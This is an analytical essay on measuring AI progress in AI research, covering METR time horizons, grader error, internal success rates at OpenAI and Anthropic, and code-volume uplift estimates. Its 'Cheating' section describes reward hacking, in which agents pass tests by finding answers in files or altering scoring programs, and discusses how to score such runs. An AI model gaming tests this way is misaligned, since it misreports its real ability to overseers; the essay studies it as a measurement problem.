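Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement at 80%. He is right that the 80% horizon is further from the limits of the suite, so METR can keep measuring it for longer. Measuring horizons at much higher success rates is impractical. METR says a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be far more sensitive to broken ones. If 3% of the tasks were impossible because of faults, even a perfect model could not reach 99%.

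### Growth rates and the choice of period

To estimate growth, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon by release date:

log₂(horizon) = *c* + *g* × date

The doubling time is 1/*g*. Like the capability index, the estimates do not use release dates, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's estimate of a 12-hour task length for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The table projects that figure one year ahead, using METR's doubling times for three periods.

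| Models in the fit | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Horizon in February 2027 (from the 228-task figure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 44 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 83 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 206 hours |

The choice of period used to estimate the doubling time alone changes the forecast nearly fivefold, from about one working week to five. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives a narrower range of forecasts, from 58 to 128 hours. So a forecaster who reports only one period's interval leaves out much of the uncertainty.

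The longest period has the most data, but it averages over years of slower progress. The shortest is closest to current conditions but relies on the fewest models. Epoch's index can be used as a rough check. Naam notes that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a gain of 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days. This is almost the same as METR's figure of 131 days since 2023. The two measures cover many of the same models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but it makes 131 days a reasonable central estimate.

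The starting point is even less certain than the growth rate. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a thirteenfold range. After a year of doubling every 131 days, that becomes 35 to 455 hours. The choice between the fastest and slowest growth rates matters more than the starting point only for forecasts more than about 20 months ahead. Starting from the fitted line instead of the newest model reduces the uncertainty, because the line draws on many models. Lee adds that, with an interval this wide, the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

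### Revisions to the tasks and the curve

METR's January update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These changes made the trend steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It also moved to new testing software, which had a smaller effect.

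On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty on extreme values in the fit. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one to two months of progress at recent rates. The effect on the growth rate is smaller. If only the newest horizon in a two-year trend fell by 20%, a doubling time of 89 days would become about 93.

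Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line did. It changed horizon estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and moved some of those estimates outside METR's 95% intervals.

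METR's chart is still useful as a record of progress. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities directly and rescaled them, the result was almost identical to METR's horizons. The problem is greater for long-range forecasts. The table's 206 hours is nearly seven times the length of the longest tasks in the suite, and no one knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate for longer tasks.

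### The ceiling of the test suite

Estimating a horizon requires some tasks the model can do and some it cannot. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as "nearly saturated". Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those.

In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or longer. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

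With so few long tasks, a single result can change the estimate greatly. Suppose a model's horizon depended only on five tasks of about 20 hours each, and β were 0.4. Solving three of them would give a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, while solving four would give about 220 hours. METR's fit also uses the shorter tasks, which limits such swings, but those tasks provide little information about the task length at which a very capable model starts to fail.

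### Fitting a trend to a lower bound

Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only that the true value lies beyond some limit. "At least 16 hours" is censored, and recording it as exactly 16 makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose five models, released six months apart, have true horizons of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours. On a suite that cannot measure beyond 16 hours, their recorded horizons would be 4, 8, 16, 16 and 16. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these values gives a doubling time of 12 months instead of the true 6.

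Leaving out the last two models would solve the problem in this example, because the data have no noise. In real data, a model near the limit is more likely to stay in the sample if its measured horizon happens to be too low, so the trend would still be too flat.

A better method is to use the probability that the horizon exceeds the limit. For a model with a measured horizon, the forecaster calculates how likely that value is under a proposed trend line, as in an ordinary fit. For a censored model, the forecaster calculates

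P(horizon ≥ 16) = 1 − Φ((log₂ 16 − *m*) / *s*)

where *m* is the line's prediction for log₂ of the horizon, *s* is the typical scatter around the line and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best line is the one that makes all the observations together most likely. If *s* is half a doubling, a line that predicts 8 hours gives the observation a probability of only 2%. Lines that predict 32 and 128 hours give it 98% and almost 100%.

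The censored model is therefore strong evidence against slow growth but barely distinguishes fast growth from very fast growth. Forecasters need other evidence, such as a capability index or harder tasks, to set the upper end of the forecast. The limit for Mythos Preview is also not strict, since its interval starts at 8.5 hours. A forecaster with METR's run-by-run data could avoid choosing a cutoff by fitting the curves for all models and the trend together.

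### Cheating

An agent can pass a test without doing the work, for example by finding the answer in a file or altering the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people review each flagged run before METR settles its score.

In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. The two higher figures are also far above the 16 hours that the suite can measure reliably.

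Such a large spread is possible because the curve is so shallow. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which it solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. If these attempts alone set the horizon and β is 0.4, the results are:

| Treatment of the four cheating runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | 8 hours |
| Leave out | 67% | 53 hours |
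| Count as successes | 80% | 177 hours |

When a model cheats on a task, counting the run as a failure makes sense for someone who wants to know how much usable work the model delivers, but it may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving these runs out is fair only if the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when a task is too hard. Counting them as successes measures the model's ability to satisfy the scoring program. For forecasts of useful work, counting them as failures is safest, provided the forecaster does so for every model in the trend. Cheating that METR fails to detect counts as success, so if newer models hide it better, the trend will be too steep.

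### Longer and less tidy tasks

A model's time horizon depends on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. For video understanding, the time a task took humans was a poor predictor of whether a model would succeed. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Naam puts 80% horizons for research work inside OpenAI and Google at minutes rather than hours.

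METR has tried a measure, the expenditure horizon, that does not depend on pass-or-fail tasks. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Six models had estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300, and the best of them made training about 1.5% faster. The measure is not limited by the length of the longest task in a test set, but this trial covers only one narrow problem. METR's estimate that human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain is also very uncertain.

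Mythos Preview was the last model METR added to the chart based on the 228 tasks. On November 20, 2026, METR published new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

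The longer tasks make it possible to measure longer horizons, but estimates of how long they take people depend partly on judgement. If METR's estimates for these tasks were double the true times, horizons in that range would also be double what they should be, an error equal to about four months of progress.

The update also gives a first indication of how far the trend extends beyond tasks that a program can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

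## Success rates on a laboratory's own research work

A laboratory can count how many of the jobs its researchers give to agents in their normal work the agents finish, whereas METR has to find or write its tasks and pay people to time them. The laboratory's count is more direct evidence of whether AI can do AI research, but it is harder to interpret because the jobs change from month to month, few come with an answer key, and researchers decide which ones the agents get.

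### How OpenAI measures success

OpenAI published its first figures of this kind in September 2026, using records of its research staff's sessions with coding agents. An AI agent (an "agentic classifier") examined each session and judged whether the coding agent had succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need to do them. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

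Success rates generally rose between January and July, but researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months.

The November update covers the period through October and reports what agents completed on their own. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, notes that OpenAI also changed its method, so a forecaster should not join the two series. OpenAI reports that between March and October, unaided success rose from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks and from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks. The October success rate on the longer tasks was therefore higher than the March rate on tasks half as long.

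Success rates depend heavily on the kind of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* lists 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train and are tested, in addition to the 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for inference code. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds broader categories for August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. Agents do best at reading something and reporting on it, and worst at building something that must work inside a large system.

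Leaving out uncertain outcomes could greatly change the measured success rate. If 30% of sessions had no clear result and agents succeeded in 46% of the rest, the success rate for all sessions could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. A researcher who gives up on a hopeless session may leave no record of failure, in which case the published rate would be too high.

The time estimates introduce a different error. METR timed people on most of its tasks, while OpenAI only estimates how long a person would take. If an estimate is twice the true time, a two-to-four-hour task is counted among the four-to-eight-hour ones and probably raises their success rate. Overestimates and underestimates together make the success rates on short and long tasks look closer than they are.

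### What grading errors do to the trend

A grader can reject good work or accept bad work. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. The observed success rate combines the two:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

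OpenAI's September report has no accuracy figures for the classifier, so the values in this table are hypothetical. The first row assumes a perfect grader.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | 2–4 hours, March to October | Growth | 4–8 hours, March to October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 23% to 46% | 2.0× | 13% to 35% | 2.7× |
| 90% | 90% | 16% to 45% | 2.8× | 4% to 31% | 8.3× |
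| 80% | 95% | 24% to 55% | 2.3× | 11% to 40% | 3.8× |

Even a grader whose error rates never change can distort the growth ratio. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the correction takes seven points off the March figure for the shorter tasks but only one point off October's. Most tasks failed in March, so the grader had many more chances to accept a failure by mistake than to reject a success. By October the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. If the grader's only errors were rejected successes, the ratio would not change, because both months' figures would shrink by the same factor.

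In March, the grader passed 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Even if agents had failed all of them, it would still have passed a share equal to 1 − specificity, the rate at which it accepts failed work. Apart from chance, that rate therefore cannot have been above about 13% for those tasks at that time.

The grader may have become more lenient since. Better agents produce failures that are harder to spot, and TechRadar reports that apparently finished work at OpenAI can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. But the change would have to be very large to explain the whole trend. If the grader's sensitivity stayed at 90% and the true success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks stayed at 16%, the grader would have to accept 37% of failed work, instead of 10%, to produce the 46% observed in October. A laboratory could rule this out with little work by having people recheck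 200 failed sessions a month. If the grader had wrongly passed 10% of them, the standard error on that share would be about two percentage points.

### Which tasks researchers delegate

Researchers give agents work they expect agents to do well, so the success rate on delegated tasks is likely to be higher than it would be on all research tasks. As the agents improve, researchers also try them on harder work, which brings the success rate back down.

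Suppose a team has 100 tasks a month of three kinds and delegates only those with at least a 40% chance of success:

| Tasks | Chance of success in March | Delegated in March? | Chance of success in October | Delegated in October? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 easy | 60% | Yes | 90% | Yes |
| 60 medium | 10% | No | 40% | Yes |
| 20 hard | 10% | No | 10% | No |

The success rate on delegated tasks falls from 60% to 53% from March to October, even though the agents have become much better at most tasks and worse at none. The number of tasks they complete rises from 12 to 42. If all 100 tasks had been delegated, the agents would have completed 20% in March and 44% in October. A forecaster who saw only the delegated tasks would conclude that progress had stopped.

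OpenAI's pool of tasks seems to have shifted both toward work where agents succeed less often and toward work where they succeed more often. In September OpenAI reported that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would lower the success rate. It also found notable growth in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the November figures. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for these shifts, because a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job fall in the same group.

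A change in the mix of tasks probably does not explain the whole rise. The lowest rate that OpenAI singled out in November was 25%, for inference code, which is still above the 23% that agents achieved on all two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The comparison is rough because the rates by kind of work may cover tasks of all lengths. Researchers may also have learned to write clearer instructions and to recognise which tasks are hopeless. This would raise the success rate and help OpenAI, but it would not mean that the models had become more capable.

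### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research and development Claude does and how closely people direct it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, presents this figure, the R&D Automation Index, alongside data on the oversight of agents and on computing power. To build the index, the company examined Slack messages and other work records, and used its own models to rate the work on a scale that Epoch AI had developed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes four of the six levels:

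| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | AI plays no part |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI can do large parts of the task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI can do most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, decides what to do, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without a person |

Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. Someone still has to decide that a task is worth doing before Claude can lead it. The levels describe how people and AI divide the work, so the index can rise without the work getting better.

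iProfesional's *Anthropic midió cuánto trabajo hace Claude y ya llega al 26%* reports that Anthropic examined about 15,000 individual tasks from July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories, 378 of which were specific tasks. With a random sample of that size, chance would rarely move a share of 26% by even one percentage point. Weighting could move it much more. If the index counts every task equally and the tasks that Claude leads are on average half as long as the others, they take up only 15% of working time.

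The index also counts only tasks above a cutoff, which makes steady progress look uneven. Suppose tasks vary along a bell curve in how much of the work Claude can take over, and the whole curve shifts by the same amount every three months. If the share above the cutoff was 1% in February and 26% in August, the full series would be:

| Month | Share that Claude leads |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | 1% |
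| May 2026 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 26% |
| November 2026 | 58% |
| February 2027 | 85% |

The share seems to rise suddenly in the summer even though Claude improves at a constant pace. A straight line through the February and August figures would give 51% for February 2027 instead of 85%. With only two published values, a forecaster has little basis for choosing between these forecasts. The 26-fold rise also does not measure how much faster research has become.

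Using Claude as a rater is an obvious weakness. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across laboratories. The February figure of below 1% is some reassurance, because a rater that wrongly put 10% of tasks at AL4 would have produced a higher figure. But mistakes are most likely near the boundary between AL3 and AL4, and there were probably many more such borderline tasks by August, so the same rater could have made many more errors then than in February.

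Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about the same access as its internal risk assessment teams and have them monitor metrics such as this one. If people who did not know Claude's answers rated even a few hundred tasks, their ratings would show how far to trust the 26%.

### Tests with a fixed task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of real coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. A Claude judge counted a session as a success only if the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing corrections. Comparing this 76% with OpenAI's 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks is a poor way to judge which company has better agents, because Anthropic sorted its tasks by how open-ended they were and OpenAI by length. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can shift its rates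 in the short term.

A fixed test avoids this difficulty. At every model release, Anthropic gives the new model code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3-fold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

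Every model gets the same task and is scored on measured run time, so the improvement is hard to dispute. Its implications for research are much less clear. A threefold speed-up cuts a one-hour run to 20 minutes, which saves 40 minutes. Raising the speed-up to 52-fold cuts the run to 69 seconds, which saves only about 19 minutes more. Engineers have probably already removed much of the waste from the code for a laboratory's largest training runs, so Claude would find less to improve there. The human benchmark also covers only eight hours of work, so it doesn't show how much a person could speed up the code in a month.

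Anthropic used a second test to study judgement. It searched sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher took a detour that set the work back. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%.

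Anthropic deliberately chose moments at which the researcher had done badly, so the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The same models would look poor on a sample of moments when the researcher had made an excellent choice. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the human choice only as a fixed baseline for comparing models. The selection matters less for that purpose, but 129 cases is a small sample. The two rates differ by 13 points, with a standard error of about 6 if they are treated as independent, so the improvement is likely to be real but its size is very uncertain. The judge might also prefer suggestions that resemble its own, and newer models may resemble it more.

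In a more ambitious trial, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that they closed. Two researchers closed about 23% of it in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic deploys. The agents had clearly solved the problem as scored, but the score did not measure whether they had produced something Anthropic could use.

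### Naam's case against the benchmark horizons

In November 2026 Naam argued that data from real work contradict METR's time horizons and the forecasts based on them. He estimated that AI models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Google's data, from the release of its Gemini Argon model, cover only one period. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools that agents use.

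He compared these figures with the 80% horizons predicted from ECI scores, which were 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The gap was more than a hundredfold for the original *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its fast scenario for coding, AI models would by now complete software tasks that take people months. Its forecasters have since updated their projections.

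Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than these forecasts imply. For long-range forecasts, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 22 months at METR's rate of one every 131 days. Forecasts for real work would then need to be 22 months later but could keep the same growth rate. If real-work horizons are also growing more slowly, the delay will get longer every year.

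Part of the gap comes from METR's use of contractors who are new to the project. Naam accepts that an expert in the field might work up to ten times as fast as these contractors. Dividing the gaps by ten would leave 3.3 and 4.1, or seven to nine months of progress. Ten is the top of the range, so the remaining gap is probably larger.

The tasks also differ. Lee notes that workplace tasks, unlike those in a benchmark, often depend on other tasks and other people, and their goals can change along the way. In a list of differences that Witkin quotes, METR says its tasks involve no interaction with other agents and few penalties for mistakes. Success also falls with task length in ordinary use, as Anthropic found in January 2026 in its Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude. METR's horizons and the real-work horizons can both be correct, because they describe different kinds of tasks.

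This explanation is a defense of the benchmark, but not of every forecast that relies on it. Naam is right that it is an error to read an 80% horizon of several hours as the length of research job an agent can reliably do alone, although the exact factors of 33 and 41 are uncertain.

An 80% unaided success rate is also a demanding standard for supervised work. Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of finishing a three-hour task. A researcher takes 20 minutes to check the result and does the task by hand if the agent has failed. The researcher then spends just under two hours per task on average instead of three. Agents can speed up research considerably on tasks far longer than 16 minutes. The saving shrinks if the check takes longer or misses errors, and OpenAI's staff report that agents often need close supervision. Naam's figures are therefore a better guide to when agents can work alone than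 to how much agents help today.

His claim about growth is weaker. If researchers gave agents harder jobs between June and October, the measured horizon would have grown more slowly than the agents' ability, as in the example of the 100 tasks. METR's benchmark does not have this problem, because every model attempts the same tasks.

The 80% horizon is also hard to estimate from OpenAI's data, which group tasks into wide ranges of estimated time. One can test this roughly by placing the two-to-four-hour tasks at 2.8 hours and the four-to-eight-hour tasks at 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, and drawing METR's type of curve through the October success rates. The table shows how the estimate changes if the success rate for the longer tasks is three percentage points lower or higher than OpenAI reported.

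| October success on 4–8 hour tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 2.3 hours | 28 minutes |
| 35% (reported) | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 38% | 2.0 hours | 7 minutes |

A change of six points barely affects the 50% horizon but cuts the 80% horizon to a quarter. Results for shorter tasks would narrow the range, but an analyst would still have to choose a curve and decide where in each group the typical task lies. Errors in the time estimates flatten the curve, which tends to make the 80% horizon too short.

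By the same method, the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months, which is fairly close to METR's benchmark trend. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes, which looks like the slow growth that Naam reports. But if the grader had 90% sensitivity and specificity, the corrected 80% horizon would have fallen from 46 minutes to 26, even though success rates rose at both task lengths. The corrected 50% horizon would have doubled only about every ten months. Two success rates are therefore not enough to estimate either horizon's growth reliably when grading errors of this size are plausible.

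A slow rise in the 80% horizon could still be real. Some tasks fail because the instructions are unclear or a tool breaks, and a better model may not fix that. If 15% of tasks fail for such reasons, the model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so the 80% horizon would stay short well after the 50% horizon had grown. Naam's adjustment tries to remove these failures, but the result depends on how common they are.

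The comparison between the two groups of tasks is more reliable than any of these horizon estimates. Constant grading error rates can change the size of a gap in success rates but not its direction, so the October agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than the March agents did on two-to-four-hour ones. Unless researchers had switched to easier tasks within each group, the length of task that agents complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Forecasters can combine this with Naam's finding about reliability to conclude that agents are attempting much longer research tasks with some success, but still need supervision on tasks that benchmarks suggest they could handle alone.

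## Counts of AI use, code and spending

Laboratories count how much their staff use AI, how much code it writes and what the use would cost at market prices, because a success rate of 46% means more if researchers give agents a thousand jobs a week than if they give them ten. These counts have grown much faster than any measure of capability. OpenAI's agents ran 11 times as long per researcher in October 2026 as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). OpenAI's internal capability index, meanwhile, rose only slightly faster than Epoch's long-run figure.

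### The main counts

| Count | Earlier value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of code merged at Anthropic | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day (2024 = 1) | 1 | 8, second quarter of 2026 |
| AI-generated share of new code at Google | n/a | 50%, results call for the fourth quarter of 2025 |
| Daily agent use, median OpenAI researcher | Over $600, mid-August 2026 | $2,400, October 2026 |
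| Daily agent use, 90th percentile at OpenAI | Over $7,000, mid-August 2026 | $23,000, October 2026 |

Anthropic counts the lines of code merged, or accepted, into its shared codebase that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have given a higher figure, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The lower figure may be an underestimate, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the lines not attributed to Claude include files that software generated automatically. The Google figure, which Chan and colleagues take from Alphabet's results call, is for "new code", so the gap between 50% and 80% is partly due to different definitions.

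Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in output per engineer but gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and as 2021–2025 in another. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so any of those years would give the same multiple. It began to climb in 2025, so an eightfold rise over a baseline that included 2025 would be a larger gain than an eightfold rise over 2024.

OpenAI also changed how it counts agent time. For mid-August, it reported 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) per human workday. The October figure, 5.7, is per researcher per calendar day. If researchers work five days in seven, that is about 8 per working day, so agent time rose roughly 2.6-fold in two months, rather than the 1.8-fold obtained by comparing the published figures directly.

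### Why the counts are poor measures of capability

A share, like a success rate, cannot exceed 100%, so it is better projected through its odds than along a straight line. The usual scale is log-odds, ln(share / (1 − share)), which has no upper limit. If Claude's share was 3% in February 2025 and 80% in May 2026, its log-odds rose from −3.5 to 1.4. If the log-odds kept rising at that pace, the share would be 94% four months later, while a straight line through the two shares would reach 100%. The real curve may level off lower, since some of the remaining lines are in automatically generated files that Claude will never write.

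The share of code written by Claude also doesn't measure its volume. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, Claude's code amounts to 6.4 times the engineer's 2024 output. At most, Claude has replaced all of that earlier output, so code equal to at least 5.4 times the 2024 output is additional.

Much of this additional code is probably worth less per line. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned anyone to the job for that long. Anthropic itself believes the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The same inflation appears outside the laboratories. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about one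 billion commits (saved code changes) in 2025 and was on pace for 14 billion in 2026.

Spending depends on both price and quantity. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token (the unit of text that models process) fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025 for the same level of performance. At that rate, a constant budget would have bought at least 3.3 times as much work of a given quality each year as the year before. Switching to a more expensive model raises spending even if the researcher asks for the same work. OpenAI's dollar figures use list prices, which its researchers do not pay, and a researcher's use of $2,400 of agent time a day does not show that the results are worth that much.

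Counts and spending grow by multiplication, so the logarithm is the natural scale for them. The venture investor Tunguz puts the median OpenAI researcher's daily use at $14 in late March, and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives $1,500 for September. The series climbs ever more steeply in dollars, but a log scale shows growth slowing from one doubling every 26 days between March and mid-August to one about every six weeks between September and October. Even the slower pace cannot last, because another year of it would bring the median to about $750,000 a day.

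When a series starts near zero, its growth multiple depends mostly on the starting month. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in its research department rose 56-fold from November 2025 to June 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that agent output for the typical research employee rose 124-fold from December to August. Neither multiple is strong evidence of how much the models improved.

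People also take time to adopt what a model can already do. Median use in OpenAI's legal department rose 13-fold over the months when it rose 56-fold in research. Lawyers, recruiters and finance staff did not do most of their AI work with Codex, the company's coding agent, until about April 2026, but they then switched faster than the research department had. Outside the company, people on individual ChatGPT plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, according to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*. Better models may explain some of that growth, but habit probably explains part of it, so use could keep rising for months after capability stopped improving.

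### The bottleneck formula

To get from faster coding to faster research, a forecaster needs to know how much of the work is coding. Take a project that lasts one unit of time, with a fraction *f* spent on coding. If AI makes coding *s* times faster and changes nothing else, the coding takes *f*/*s* and the rest still takes 1 − *f*. Therefore:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole project becomes 1.8 times faster. Coding then takes 11% of the project's new total time, so making it 16 times faster instead of eight would raise the overall speed-up only to 1.9. The speed-up could not exceed 2 even if coding took no time.

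Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has already seen an example of it, when engineers produced more code and human review became a bottleneck. Claude now reads every proposed change before it is merged. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on old code, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If review gets faster too, AI speeds up a larger share of the work, and the ceiling on the overall speed-up rises.

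The formula uses the speed of coding, but Anthropic's eightfold figure measures the amount of code. If each project took a fixed amount of code, engineers who finished projects 1.8 times as fast would merge 1.8 times as much. With half their time spent on other work, they could never merge more than twice as much. An eightfold rise therefore means that engineers are putting more code into each project or doing projects that consist mostly of code.

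### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has used this observation to estimate uplift, meaning how many times more a researcher produces with AI than without it. His simplest model is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs two inputs:

output = code^α × (other work)^(1 − α)

Here α is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. In this model, researchers who divide their time optimally keep the same split when coding gets faster. If AI does not help with the other work, the amount of that work stays the same, so eight times the code yields 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output.

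The result might seem to depend on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 if the two are useful only in fixed proportions, which gives the bottleneck formula, and 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case. In the general version:

uplift = (α × *s*^(σ − 1) + 1 − α)^(1/(σ − 1))

growth in code = *s*^σ × uplift^(1 − σ)

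Setting the growth in code to 8 and α to one half gives:

| σ | Coding speed per hour (*s*) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, only an enormous gain in coding speed could have produced eight times as much code, and that gain frees researchers for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers move their time into coding, so a smaller gain in speed is enough to produce the same increase.

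The estimate is much more sensitive to α, the share of time spent on coding before AI. The Cobb-Douglas uplift is 1.9 if α is 30% and 4.3 if it is 70%. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about α.

Critics mostly doubt that a line of code in 2026 is equivalent to a line in 2024. AI tends to write longer code for the same function. In METR's early-2025 trial with open-source developers, the ten who had tasks both with and without AI added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Dividing the eightfold rise by a central value of 1.83 reduces the uplift to 2.1. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as long and half of it nearly worthless, which would leave a 2.7-fold rise in useful code and an uplift of 1.6.

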